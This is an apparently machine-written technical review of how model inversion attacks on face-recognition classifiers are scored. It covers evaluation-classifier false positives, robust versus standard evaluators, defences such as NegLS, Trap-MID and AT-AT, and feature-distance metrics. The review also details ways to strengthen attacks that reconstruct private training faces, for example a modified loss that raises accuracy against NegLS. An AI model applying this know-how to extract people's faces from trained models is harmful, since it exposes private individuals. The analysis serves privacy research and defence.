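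Failed reconstructions may well be wrong faces of that sort. The attack selects and adjusts them to match what T encodes about the target, so they may have the right sex, age, hair and face shape and still show somebody else. Because E must assign every image to an identity, it may choose the target even if the likeness is slight. The control faces were not selected for likeness to the people whose names they received. The gap between 89% and 0.94% could therefore come from partial resemblance, features that people cannot see, or both.

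The reason E accepts an image affects how much private information the attack exposes. If the image partially resembles the target, the attack doesn't reveal the person's face but may reveal their hair colour or approximate age. If E is responding to a meaningless texture, the attack may reveal nothing that a person could use.

A better control would use natural look-alikes. Researchers could search a large public collection for real faces that T scores highly for a given target, remove any that show the target, and pass the rest to E. They should match these faces to the failed reconstructions by T's score and, if possible, by how similar people find them to the target. If E accepted the look-alikes about as often as the failed reconstructions, partial resemblance would be a sufficient explanation. If it accepted them much less often, the optimisation must have added something that natural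 faces lack. It would be hard to find enough natural faces that score as high as optimised images can.

The Plug & Play attack's initial candidates could provide another control. The attack ranks them by T's score and optimises the best ones, so E could score those before and after optimisation while people rate how much each version resembles the target. Both versions come from the same generator, so artefacts of generated images would be less likely to explain any difference between them. If E's acceptance rose sharply during optimisation but the human ratings did not, this would be much more direct evidence of adversarial features.

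One result from Ho and colleagues tests the causal claim in another way. They kept the same attack and the same E, an InceptionV3, but changed how T was built or trained. Each version of T below is a ResNet-101 with a defence against model inversion. Skip connections are shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

| Version of T | Failures accepted by E | Genuine reconstructions accepted by E |
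|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| Some skip connections removed | 40.7% | 54.9% |
| Skip connections removed after a first stage of training | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Early layers kept from public pretraining | 31.3% | 42.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 14.9% | 30.7% |

Ho and colleagues attribute the lower acceptance of failures to weaker transfer from T to E. When T's early layers come from public pretraining, for example, only its later layers learn from the private photographs, whereas every layer of E does, so the two networks share fewer learned features. Earlier research also found that skip connections help adversarial examples transfer. Negative label smoothing, which exaggerates the gap between the right label and the others during training, may make T's gradients less like E's.

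These explanations are plausible, but the right-hand column shows that E also accepted far fewer of the genuine reconstructions from the defended models. If the defences had only removed adversarial features, E should still have accepted most of the genuine images. Ho and colleagues suggest that the defended models learn more general features, which makes their reconstructions less like the photographs E was trained on. This could also explain part of the fall in accepted failures. The first row is more informative. With a standard T, E accepted 90% of the genuine reconstructions and 83% of the failures, so its decision hardly depended on whether the image showed the target.

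### Model inversion overfitting

Some images satisfy T but do not transfer to other models. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) calls this model inversion overfitting, by analogy with ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the accidental details of its training data and does badly on new data. In model inversion, the attack adjusts the image while the model stays fixed. An overfitted image matches the accidental details of T's parameters without capturing the person's identity, so it should do badly on a new model.

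One experiment looked for reconstructions that satisfy the classifier without resembling the target. It used the method of Chen and colleagues to attack IR152, a 152-layer network, and produced 1,500 reconstructions, which were then passed to a VGG16 network trained on the private data. For 26.7% of the images, the identity loss was low on IR152 but high on VGG16, which means IR152 gave the target identity a high probability and VGG16 did not.

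This does not contradict Ho and colleagues' results. An overfitted image lowers attack accuracy because it exploits quirks that only T has and an independent E will usually reject it, whereas a transferable false positive raises attack accuracy by exploiting something that T and E share. Disagreement between two networks is also only indirect evidence about whether the face resembles the target, since VGG16 may have missed some good likenesses.

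Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues' remedy is to make the image satisfy several models at once. An attacker does not have the private data and so cannot train more classifiers on it. But the attacker can train other networks on public images to reproduce T's outputs, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The search then minimises

L = [ L_id(x; y, T) + Σ_i L_id(x; y, M_i) ] / (N + 1)

where L_id is the identity loss for image x and target y, and M_1 to M_N are the distilled networks. In the face experiments N was 3, so T's own loss had a weight of one quarter.

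This model augmentation raised the attack accuracy in every case they tested. With FFHQ as public data, Chen and colleagues' attack on IR152 improved from 52.9% to 64.1%. With CelebA as public data, Zhang and colleagues' attack on face.evoLve improved from 27.1% to 74.1%. Their other measure, the distance to the nearest private photograph, also fell, but they calculated it in E's feature space, so it could fail to reflect the same flaws that E doesn't detect.

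Whether the extra hits look more like the target depends on how far the networks share quirks. If each network has its own, an image cannot exploit all of them at once, and the easiest way to satisfy every network may be to look like the target. Model augmentation would then turn failures into genuine reconstructions. If the networks share quirks, the search will discard features that work only on T and keep those that work on all the networks, and E would be more likely to accept the resulting false positives. Distilled networks could be especially prone to this because they learn about the target only by copying T and may copy its mistakes.

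An image can satisfy several networks and still be unrecognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also bred images against three networks with different architectures, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, they obtained fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires each network to be at least 70% confident. They did not test these images on a fourth network, so the result does not show that the images would transfer better than ones bred against a single network.

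Ho and colleagues' data allow a more direct test. They include Chen and colleagues' attack with and without LOMMA, an add-on that combines model augmentation with a new identity loss. Each arrow in the table runs from the original attack to the version with LOMMA, and the multimodal model is again used to determine which images show the target. The last column is the share of images that failed to show the target multiplied by the share of those failures that E classified as the target.

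| Target model and public data | Show the target | Failures accepted by E | False positives among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CelebA | 70% → 80% | 70% → 91% | 21% → 18% |
| VGG16, FFHQ | 38% → 55% | 41% → 62% | 26% → 28% |
| IR152, FFHQ | 38% → 45% | 51% → 78% | 32% → 43% |
| FaceNet64, FFHQ | 36% → 46% | 52% → 70% | 33% → 37% |

Both effects seem to be present. LOMMA produced more genuine reconstructions in every row, and E was more likely to classify the remaining failures as the target. With CelebA as public data, failures fell enough that false positives became rarer overall, but with FFHQ, which matches the private photographs less well, false positives became more common. The discrepancy is largest in the IR152 row, where attack accuracy rose by about 26 points, from 52% to 78%, while the share of images that showed the target rose by only 7 points.

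These figures don't isolate the effect of using several models, because LOMMA also changes the loss. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested model augmentation separately, but they scored it only with measures that depend on E. Human judgements of those reconstructions would show how much of the 11-point gain on IR152 with FFHQ came from better likenesses.

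## How the choice of evaluation classifier changes the result

If T and E share the features behind a false positive, an evaluator with different features should score the same images differently. Smith and colleagues tested this by scoring each attack's saved reconstructions with both a standard evaluation classifier and a robust one, trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. For one target model, switching to the robust evaluator raised the attack accuracy from 43% to 90%.

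### Robust and non-robust features

The experiment builds on an explanation of adversarial examples by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The definitions are then

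Useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Robust: average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is any permitted change to the image, usually one too small to see. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the permitted changes can shift f by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If they can always shift f by 2, the worst-case average is −1.5. The feature still helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class, so it is non-robust.

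In ordinary training, a classifier learns to use any feature that helps it classify images, whether or not people can see that feature. Adversarial training searches for the small perturbation of each training image that most increases the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier on the perturbed image. Features that such a perturbation can reverse no longer help, so the classifier has to rely more on robust features.

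To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them to match. The new labels looked wrong to people. A classifier trained only on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues think adversarial examples transfer between classifiers because the classifiers learn the same patterns of this kind.

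Later research complicates this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. An image that exploits a bug in T should rarely fool E. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since useful features should be enough to learn good image representations from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In a face, the equivalent might be the corner of an eye. An image that E classifies as the target because of such a feature could contain a real fragment of the target's appearance without being recognisable.

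An evaluator that relies on non-robust features can therefore accept a stranger's face that carries the right pattern, or reject a good likeness that lacks it. A robust evaluator should depend more on visible structure, but it still isn't equivalent to a human judge. Tang and colleagues found with FaceNet that training against invisible changes gave little protection against large, visible ones.

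### The same images under two evaluators

Smith and colleagues ran the Plug & Play attack on 13 versions of a ResNet-152 for each of two datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA, targeting 100 people each time. They used two Inception-v3 networks as evaluators, one standard and one robust. For the robust one, they used perturbations of up to 0.031 per pixel, about 8/255 of the pixel range. On test photographs from FaceScrub, the standard evaluator was 96.9% accurate and the robust one 93.3%. On CelebA, the figures were 91.2% and 83.4%.

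The table gives the top-1 attack accuracy.

| Target model | FaceScrub, standard E | FaceScrub, robust E | CelebA, standard E | CelebA, robust E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| BiDO (limits how far inner layers depend on the input) | 75.4% | 49.4% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| Adversarial training, milder | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of training images) | 48.8% | 33.1% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
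| RoLSS (removes the last stage's skip connection) | 47.4% | 47.0% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| MIDRE (erases parts of training images) | 45.6% | 34.3% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| Trap-MID (plants decoy patterns) | 40.1% | 23.2% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| MID (limits the information in inner layers) | 39.1% | 21.9% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF (weakens the last stage's skip connection) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
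| TL-DMI (keeps early layers from public pretraining) | 15.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| NegLS (negative label smoothing) | 10.5% | 6.9% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| AT-AT (trains for non-robust features) | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

On FaceScrub, the robust evaluator gave much higher scores to the two adversarially trained models and lower scores to ten of the other eleven. Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard measure understates leakage, particularly from models that rely on visible features. The table supports this for adversarially trained models, but for most of the others on FaceScrub, the lower scores suggest, if anything, that the standard measure overstates leakage.

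The evaluators' accuracy on real photographs cannot explain these differences. On FaceScrub, the robust evaluator was only 3.6 points less accurate, but its score for the undefended model was 36 points lower. It also classified 93.4% of the reconstructions from the milder adversarially trained model as the target person, which is about the same as its accuracy on real photographs.

Because both evaluators scored the same images, their totals imply that they disagreed on at least 36% of the undefended model's reconstructions and at least 47% of those from the stronger adversarially trained model. Some of these disagreements may be near misses. The robust evaluator ranked the target first for 46.3% of the undefended model's images and in the top five for 76.1%, so many of the images for which it did not rank the target first may still partly resemble the target.

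On CelebA, the two adversarially trained models gained 30 and 47 points, and no other score moved by more than 6 points. The undefended model's score rose slightly, although it had fallen sharply on FaceScrub. With a different architecture, DenseNet-169, the undefended model's CelebA score rose much more, from 50.3% to 68.1%, while its FaceScrub score fell from 89.0% to 64.1%. Researchers therefore cannot convert one evaluator's scores into the other's by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

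The pattern on FaceScrub also held for IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate layers as well as its latent vector. Attack accuracy fell from 97.6% to 75.4% against the undefended ResNet-152 and rose from 67.7% to 97.5% against the stronger adversarially trained model.

### Which model leaks more?

The choice of evaluator can reverse the ranking of two models. The table compares three of the FaceScrub models and also gives the FaceNet distance, which measures how far the reconstructions are from the target's photographs in a third network's feature space.

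| Target model | Standard E | Robust E | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial training, milder | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The standard evaluator measures more leakage from the undefended model than from the milder adversarially trained one. The robust evaluator gives the opposite order, as does FaceNet distance. But FaceNet distance also places the stronger adversarially trained model's reconstructions further from the target than the undefended model's, which matches the standard evaluator's result. The FaceNet order is the same on CelebA, with distances of 0.822 for the milder model, 0.852 for the undefended one and 0.887 for the stronger one. FaceNet distance therefore gives a third ranking and cannot show which evaluator is right.

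The comparison between the undefended model and the milder adversarially trained one is clearer if an image counts as a hit only when both evaluators accept it. The totals don't give the exact share of images that pass this stricter rule, but they do limit it. If the evaluators accept shares a and b of the same images, the share accepted by both is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. This gives 29% to 46% for the undefended model and 61% to 68% for the milder adversarially trained one, so the latter leaks more by this rule at any values within those ranges. The range for the stronger adversarially trained model is 33% to 43%, which overlaps with the undefended model's. The rule still counts images that both evaluators wrongly accept.

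Earlier research also suggests that adversarially trained models may leak more. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) used three methods to attack classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. Inversion had seemed intractable on ordinarily trained models, but it became feasible on an adversarially trained one. They attribute this to the many meaningless images that strongly activate a class in an ordinary model, which a search tends to find first.

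Peng and colleagues offer a geometric reason. They measure how much of T's gradient lies in directions the generator can follow, on a scale where 1 means all of it. Ordinarily trained models score only slightly above a random direction. Smith and colleagues calculated this alignment score for their FaceScrub models and got 0.144 for the undefended ResNet-152 and 0.420 for the milder adversarially trained one. Pictures of the adversarially trained models' gradients also show the outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth. This suggests that these models' gradients guide the attack better, although the alignment score predicted leakage poorly across the full set of models.

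Smith and colleagues reasonably do not treat either evaluator as ground truth, since each gave its higher scores to models trained in the same way as itself. The robust evaluator may have recognised faces that the standard one missed. It may also have given robust targets higher scores because the two networks had learned similar features, the same kind of transfer that inflates scores when T and E are both standard networks. Either explanation would produce the results in the table above. To separate them, researchers would need people to judge the images on which the evaluators disagree, without knowing which model each image came from.

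### Do non-robust features make a model harder to invert?

In an earlier study, *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, the same three researchers (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) argue that relying on non-robust features makes a model resist inversion, because these features give the attack little it can turn into a recognisable face. The more common view is that a model leaks less when its inner layers depend less on the training images.

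They challenged the common view with three experiments on FaceScrub:

- They changed the settings of the BiDO defence so that a standard measure of dependence, HSIC, fell to 2.2 at the first stage of the network, compared with 71.7 for an undefended model. The attack still scored 81.5%.
- They shuffled the training labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising individual photographs. The reconstructions were much further from the training images, with a FaceNet distance of 1.249 instead of 0.768.
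- They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image. The attack scored 59.2%, against 63.4% for an undefended model of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

Shuffling the labels is a weak test because each class then contains photographs of many people and has no single face to reconstruct. In the pixel experiment, the researchers kept the same pixel positions in every image, so photographs with different poses could reveal different parts of a person's face. The model may therefore have seen considerably more than 2.2% of each face in total, and the generator could supply much of the rest.

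The causal evidence comes from a training method called anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which minimises

loss(x, y) + λ · [ min over δ of loss(x + δ, y′) ], with y′ ≠ y

The first term is the ordinary training loss. For the second, the method takes a photograph of person y, finds a tiny perturbation δ that makes the model classify it as another person y′, and trains the model to output y′ for the perturbed photograph. This rewards the model for relying on the invisible perturbation instead of the visible face. The weight λ controls the strength of the effect.

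Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to ordinary training and five to AT-AT. With AT-AT, average attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5% and average FaceNet distance rose from 0.786 to 1.216. In their main experiments, an AT-AT network was 93.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, but perturbations of 0.00001 per pixel cut its accuracy to 11.9%. Perturbations of the same size barely changed an undefended network's accuracy.

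Random assignment shows that the added training term lowered the attack's score. It is less clear that the reliance on non-robust features was the reason, because the term also changes the gradients that guide the attack. AT-AT had an alignment score of only 0.021 on FaceScrub, so the generator could follow very little of its gradient. An attack that searches differently might still find the information. Smith and colleagues tried two modified attacks, and neither beat the standard attack's 5.8% on FaceScrub. This supports the causal claim, but they did not design an attack specifically for AT-AT.

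E accepted almost none of the AT-AT images, although it should accept many if reconstructions inherit T's non-robust features and a standard E responds to them. This may be because AT-AT relies on patterns too faint for the generator to draw. If so, transferable false positives may depend on stronger patterns that the generator can draw, including fragments of visible features.

Torp and colleagues also found that robustness predicted leakage across 18 models, some undefended and the rest covering three types of defence. They predicted leakage from each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs with three sizes of perturbation, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. They excluded defences that interfere with the attack's gradients because they expected the relationship to fail there.

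Smith and colleagues refitted the relationship on 16 models and used it to predict leakage from 32 others, including the excluded types. The fit (1 is perfect) was 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator, 0.701 with the robust evaluator, and 0.740 when they also used stronger attacks. They see the better fit as a sign that standard evaluation had hidden a general relationship. But a robust evaluator that favours robust targets would also make robustness a better predictor of the score. The improvement from changing the evaluator is therefore weak evidence that the robust evaluator measures leakage more accurately.

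### A low score can mean a failed attack

A model can also get a low score because the attack searched badly. The hardened classifier mentioned at the start used the NegLS defence, and attack accuracy against it rose from 10.5% to 69.2% when Smith and colleagues changed only the attack.

NegLS trains T to be extremely confident, which leaves the attack with very small gradients. Besides increasing the step size, Smith and colleagues replaced the Plug & Play attack's loss with

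L = − Σ_j q_j · log p_j

where p_j is the probability that T gives to person j. The weight q_j is 1.05 − 0.05/C for the target and −0.05/C for everyone else, with C people in total. The small negative weights reward the search for pushing the other people's probabilities closer to zero. The loss therefore still has a useful gradient when T is almost certain of the target. They also tried the ordinary logarithmic loss with the larger step size.

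| Target model | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, best of three attacks | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, NegLS appeared safer than TL-DMI under the standard attack and much less safe under the stronger ones. The new attack also recovered more from NegLS by the other measures. The robust evaluator's score rose from 6.9% to 47.6%, and the FaceNet distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796. The researchers who proposed NegLS had tested a larger step size and the logarithmic loss separately, but not together.

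*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) is designed to mislead the search. It blends a faint pattern for each person into training images and trains T to recognise that person whenever the pattern is present. An attack can then make T recognise the person by adding the pattern to any face. E was not trained on the patterns, so it should reject such images. In a test on CelebA with a VGG16 network, Yuan and colleagues' attack scored 95.8% without a defence and 6.2% with Trap-MID. A detector that flagged 5% of ordinary photographs found the planted pattern in 78.7% of the reconstructions.

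E may have rejected these images correctly, but that does not mean T had stopped encoding the real faces. Liu and Chen's own results already suggested that it had not. Against Trap-MID, Chen and colleagues' attack scored 9.2% on its own and 61.3% with the LOMMA add-on. LOMMA's distilled networks are trained on T's outputs only for ordinary images, so they may not learn the planted patterns. Smith and colleagues' 87.3% on FaceScrub also suggests that T kept encoding the faces. Trap-MID still reduced attack accuracy in their CelebA experiment, where the best attack scored 30.2% against it and 69.5% against the undefended model.

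A fair comparison also has to strengthen the attack on the undefended model. Trap-MID's 87.3% is higher than the undefended model's 82.3% under the standard attack, but lower than the undefended model's 96.9% under the best attack. No single setting gives the strongest attack on every model. When Smith and colleagues applied the same changes to IF-GMI, the score against NegLS rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, but the score against the undefended model fell from 97.6% to at most 90.8%.

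Using the evaluation classifier E to pick the best of three attacks helps the attacker only slightly, as does using it to tune a single setting. The result is still only a lower limit on what the target model T exposes, because a fourth attack might do better.

When attack accuracy is low, the target model T's own probabilities can quickly help narrow down the reason. If T gives the final images a low probability for the target, the search has failed to meet its own objective, and the low attack accuracy is weak evidence about privacy. If T gives them a high probability but the evaluation classifier E rejects them, the cause could be overfitting, a decoy or a good likeness that E has missed.

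### Good likenesses in an unfamiliar style

E learns from photographs, but reconstructions come from a generator. If their lighting, colours, framing or texture differ enough from those of E's training photographs, E may reject a face that people would recognise. Suppose 80% of an attack's images show the target and E accepts none of the others. If E rejects 4% of the images that do show the target, the attack accuracy is about 77%. If the differences in style raise that rate to 30%, the accuracy falls to 56%, even though the images reveal just as much about the target.

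The usual experiments on public data cannot isolate this effect. Like Yuan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues got lower attack accuracy on a CelebA classifier when they trained the generator on FFHQ or FaceScrub. The generator may have produced worse likenesses, E may have missed more good ones, or both. Struppek and colleagues used a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks. Their attack still scored well, so a large difference in style does not always lead E to reject the images, but a good score does not show how many likenesses E missed.

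Ho and colleagues' attacks on defended models give more direct evidence. Of the reconstructions that a multimodal model classed as genuine, E accepted 31% of those from the model with negative label smoothing and 90% of those from the standard model, under the same attack. E's misses can therefore depend on T as well as on the generator, and they can make a defence look more effective than it is. However, the multimodal model may have classed some poor likenesses as genuine, in which case E was right to reject them.

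Researchers could measure the effect of style without running an attack. For each private individual, they could take photographs that were not used to train E and search for the latent vector that makes the generator reproduce each photograph most closely. People would then remove any copies that no longer looked like the person. If E correctly classified 95% of the original photographs but only 70% of the remaining copies, the 25-point difference would come from how E handles generated images. This would be a best case for E, because each copy keeps the pose and expression of a real photograph, and a reconstruction might not.

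## Nearest-neighbour feature distance and what it can show

Attack accuracy gives the same score to a face that E narrowly rejects and a pattern that resembles nobody. To measure differences of degree, most papers also report how far each reconstruction lies from the target's real photographs in a feature space. The usual measure, K-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN Dist), is the distance to the nearest photograph. Lower values mean a closer match.

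### Computing the distance

Let f be a network that turns an image into a list of features, X_y the private photographs of person y, and r a reconstruction meant to show that person. The nearest-neighbour feature distance is

d(r) = min over x in X_y of ‖f(r) − f(x)‖

The bars stand for straight-line (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The calculation has four steps:

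1. Pass the private photographs of person y through f and store their features.
2. Pass the reconstruction through f.
3. Calculate its distance to each photograph and keep the smallest.
4. Repeat for every reconstruction of every person and average the results.

Liu and Chen specify that a reconstruction is compared only with the target's own photographs, so it gets no credit for matching somebody else in the private data. Chen and colleagues average over five reconstructions per person, and Struppek and colleagues over 50. According to Fang and colleagues, K is usually 1 in practice, so the distance is usually measured to the single nearest photograph.

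Zhang and colleagues used this measure alongside a second one, the distance to the centroid, which is the average of the target's features:

c_y = average of f(x) over all x in X_y

centroid distance = ‖f(r) − c_y‖

The names are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues call the centroid distance Feat Dist. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024), which presents the TL-DMI defence, calls it "ℓ2 distance", although KNN Dist is also an ℓ2 distance. Struppek and colleagues write δ_eval for the nearest-neighbour distance in E's features and δ_face for the same distance in FaceNet's features. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024), which presents the MIDRE defence, confirms that both are the same concept as KNN Dist. It marks higher distances as better because it evaluates a defence, whereas papers on attacks mark lower distances as better.

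### Squared distances and unit-length features

Papers also differ on whether they square the distance. Struppek and colleagues describe squared distances, while most others, including Peng and colleagues, describe plain ones. Squaring does not change which photograph is nearest, but it can change which attack has the lower average. Suppose one attack produces two images, both at a distance of 1.0, and another produces one image at 0.2 and one at 1.5. The second attack looks better on plain distances, averaging 0.85 against 1.0, but the first looks better on squared distances, averaging 1.0 against about 1.15.

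FaceNet distances have a fixed range because of how the network represents a face. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, scaled every list of features to length 1, which places all faces on the surface of a sphere. For two such lists a and b with an angle θ between them,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

When features are scaled to unit length, the squared distance is 0 for identical features, 2 for features at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. It carries the same information as cosine similarity, which much face recognition research uses.

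Struppek and colleagues used facenet-pytorch, a public version of FaceNet, trained on the VGGFace2 dataset. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), the paper behind the NegLS defence, used the same model. The average distances in Struppek and colleagues' main experiments range from 0.69 to 1.44, which is consistent with unit-length features. But the size of the values doesn't show whether a paper squared the distances. A value of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees if it is a squared distance and about 46 degrees if it is not.

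### How the two distances can disagree

Measuring distance to the nearest photograph and measuring distance to the centroid can give opposite results. Suppose, for example, that the feature space has two dimensions and the target has four private photographs, at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Their centroid is (0, 0).

| Reconstruction | Distances to the four photographs | Nearest | Centroid |
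|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 2.5, 3.5, 3.04, 3.04 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 1, 6.08, 3.61, 5 | 1 | 3.16 |

By centroid distance, the reconstruction at (0.5, 0) is much the better one. By nearest-neighbour distance, the one at (3, 1) is.

The reason follows from expanding the squared distance from a reconstruction r to a photograph x around the centroid c, with all three written as points in feature space:

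‖r − x‖² = ‖r − c‖² + 2 (r − c)·(c − x) + ‖c − x‖²

Averaged over all the photographs, the middle term is zero, because the average of x is c. What remains is

average of ‖r − x‖² = ‖r − c‖² + V

where V, the class variance, is the average squared distance from the photographs to their centroid. In the example V is 9, and the averages are 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 for the first reconstruction and 10 + 9 = 19 for the second. V does not depend on the reconstruction, so ranking images by centroid distance is the same as ranking them by their average squared distance to all the photographs. The nearest-neighbour distance uses only the smallest of those distances and ignores the rest.

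A face that blends the target's typical features tends to have a small centroid distance, while one that matches a single unusual photograph has a small nearest-neighbour distance. This difference matters for real data because, as Struppek and colleagues note, FaceScrub photographs of one person can show different ages, hair colours and accessories. If the photographs form separate groups in feature space, the centroid may lie between them, where there are no photographs.

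Zhang and colleagues' results contain a reversal of this kind, in an experiment where the attacker had a private photograph with the centre of the face masked. The table compares the older pixel search, run against a VGG16 classifier, with the control that filled in the face from public data alone.

| Method | Centroid distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 1,651.72 | 1,871.21 | 14% |
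| Public data only | 1,866.07 | 1,772.74 | 34% |

For all three target models, the pixel search was closer to the centroid, while the control was closer to an actual photograph. Attack accuracy agreed with the nearest-neighbour distance each time, which is some reason to prefer that distance to the centroid distance, though all three measures came from the same evaluation classifier.

### Distances in the first generative attack

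Nearest-neighbour feature distance does little to distinguish among failures, as the distances from Zhang and colleagues' attack on face.evoLVe show. In that attack, the attacker started without any picture of the target.

| Method | Nearest-neighbour distance | Centroid distance | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative attack | 1,923.72 | 1,802.62 | 46% |
| Public data only | 2,368.77 | 2,425.09 | 0% |
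| Pixel search | 2,371.52 | 2,248.81 | 0% |

The control's realistic faces and the pixel search's meaningless patterns look almost nothing alike to a person, but their nearest-neighbour distances to the target's photographs in E's feature space differ by only about 0.1%. By centroid distance, the patterns are even closer to the target than the faces are. A large distance therefore cannot show whether the attack produced a stranger's face or noise.

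The generative attack's distance is 19% below that of the public-data control, which supports the conclusion from attack accuracy that T supplied information specific to the target. But there is no obvious way to translate 19% into a degree of likeness. Zhang and colleagues describe the figures as unsquared ℓ2 distances, but if they were squared, the distance itself would be only about 10% lower.

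Even a perfect likeness has a distance above zero. When the attacker started from a photograph with a masked centre, the generative attack's images averaged 1,403 against face.evoLVe, although each was built around the outer part of a genuine private photograph. In the same setting, the public-data control reached 1,773 without using T. This was closer than the 1,924 that the full attack reached with no starting photograph, yet the control's attack accuracy was lower, at 34% against 46%. Like attack accuracy, the distance partly reflects what the attacker already knew, so it needs the same control.

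### Features from E and features from FaceNet

The choice of feature extractor f matters as much as the formula. Peng and colleagues follow the common practice of using FaceNet for attacks that produce large images and E for those that produce small ones.

E has the advantage that researchers can train it for any subject, including digits and chest X-rays. But a distance in E's features is not an independent check on attack accuracy, because E calculates its class probabilities from the same features. If E produces nearly the same features for a stranger's face and the target's photographs, the stranger's face will count as a hit and also have a small distance, so the false positives described earlier could pass both tests.

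FaceNet did not learn from the private photographs as labelled by the target model's owner, so it is less likely to share accidental features with T. Its training also gives distances a more direct meaning. Schroff and colleagues trained it on groups of three photographs, two of one person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n), to satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

FaceNet was trained to place any two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people, by a margin of 0.2. The last layer of an ordinary evaluation classifier only has to separate the classes, however far apart members of the same class are. Like other neural networks, FaceNet still has blind spots, as Tang and colleagues' changed faces showed, and it is useful only for images of faces.

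Struppek and colleagues measured four attacks on a FaceScrub classifier in both feature spaces. One of them, VMI, fits a probability distribution to each target instead of searching for single images. The last row gives the average distance between two real photographs of the same person.

| Images | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance | E distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play attack | 88.5% | 0.744 | 123.9 |
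| VMI | 61.6% | 0.955 | 147.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 13.1% | 1.260 | 149.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | 5.7% | 1.437 | 158.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 0.630 | 168.3 |

All three measures rank the attacks in the same order, but the gaps between the attacks differ greatly from one measure to another. In E's features, VMI and Zhang and colleagues' attack are almost equally far from the target, although E recognises the target in nearly five times as many of VMI's images. In FaceNet's features, the two distances are clearly different. Every attack's images are also closer to the target in E's features than real photographs of the target are to one another, even for an attack where E recognises the target in only 5.7% of images.

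The order itself can also change with the network. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran the Plug & Play attack against several defended ResNet-152 classifiers. These are some of their results for CelebA:

| Target model | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance | E distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73.3% | 0.79 | 278 |
| Trap-MID | 53.9% | 0.93 | 275 |
| NegLS | 37.3% | 0.94 | 323 |
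| MIDRE | 34.8% | 1.37 | 306 |
| BiDO | 19.2% | 0.95 | 330 |

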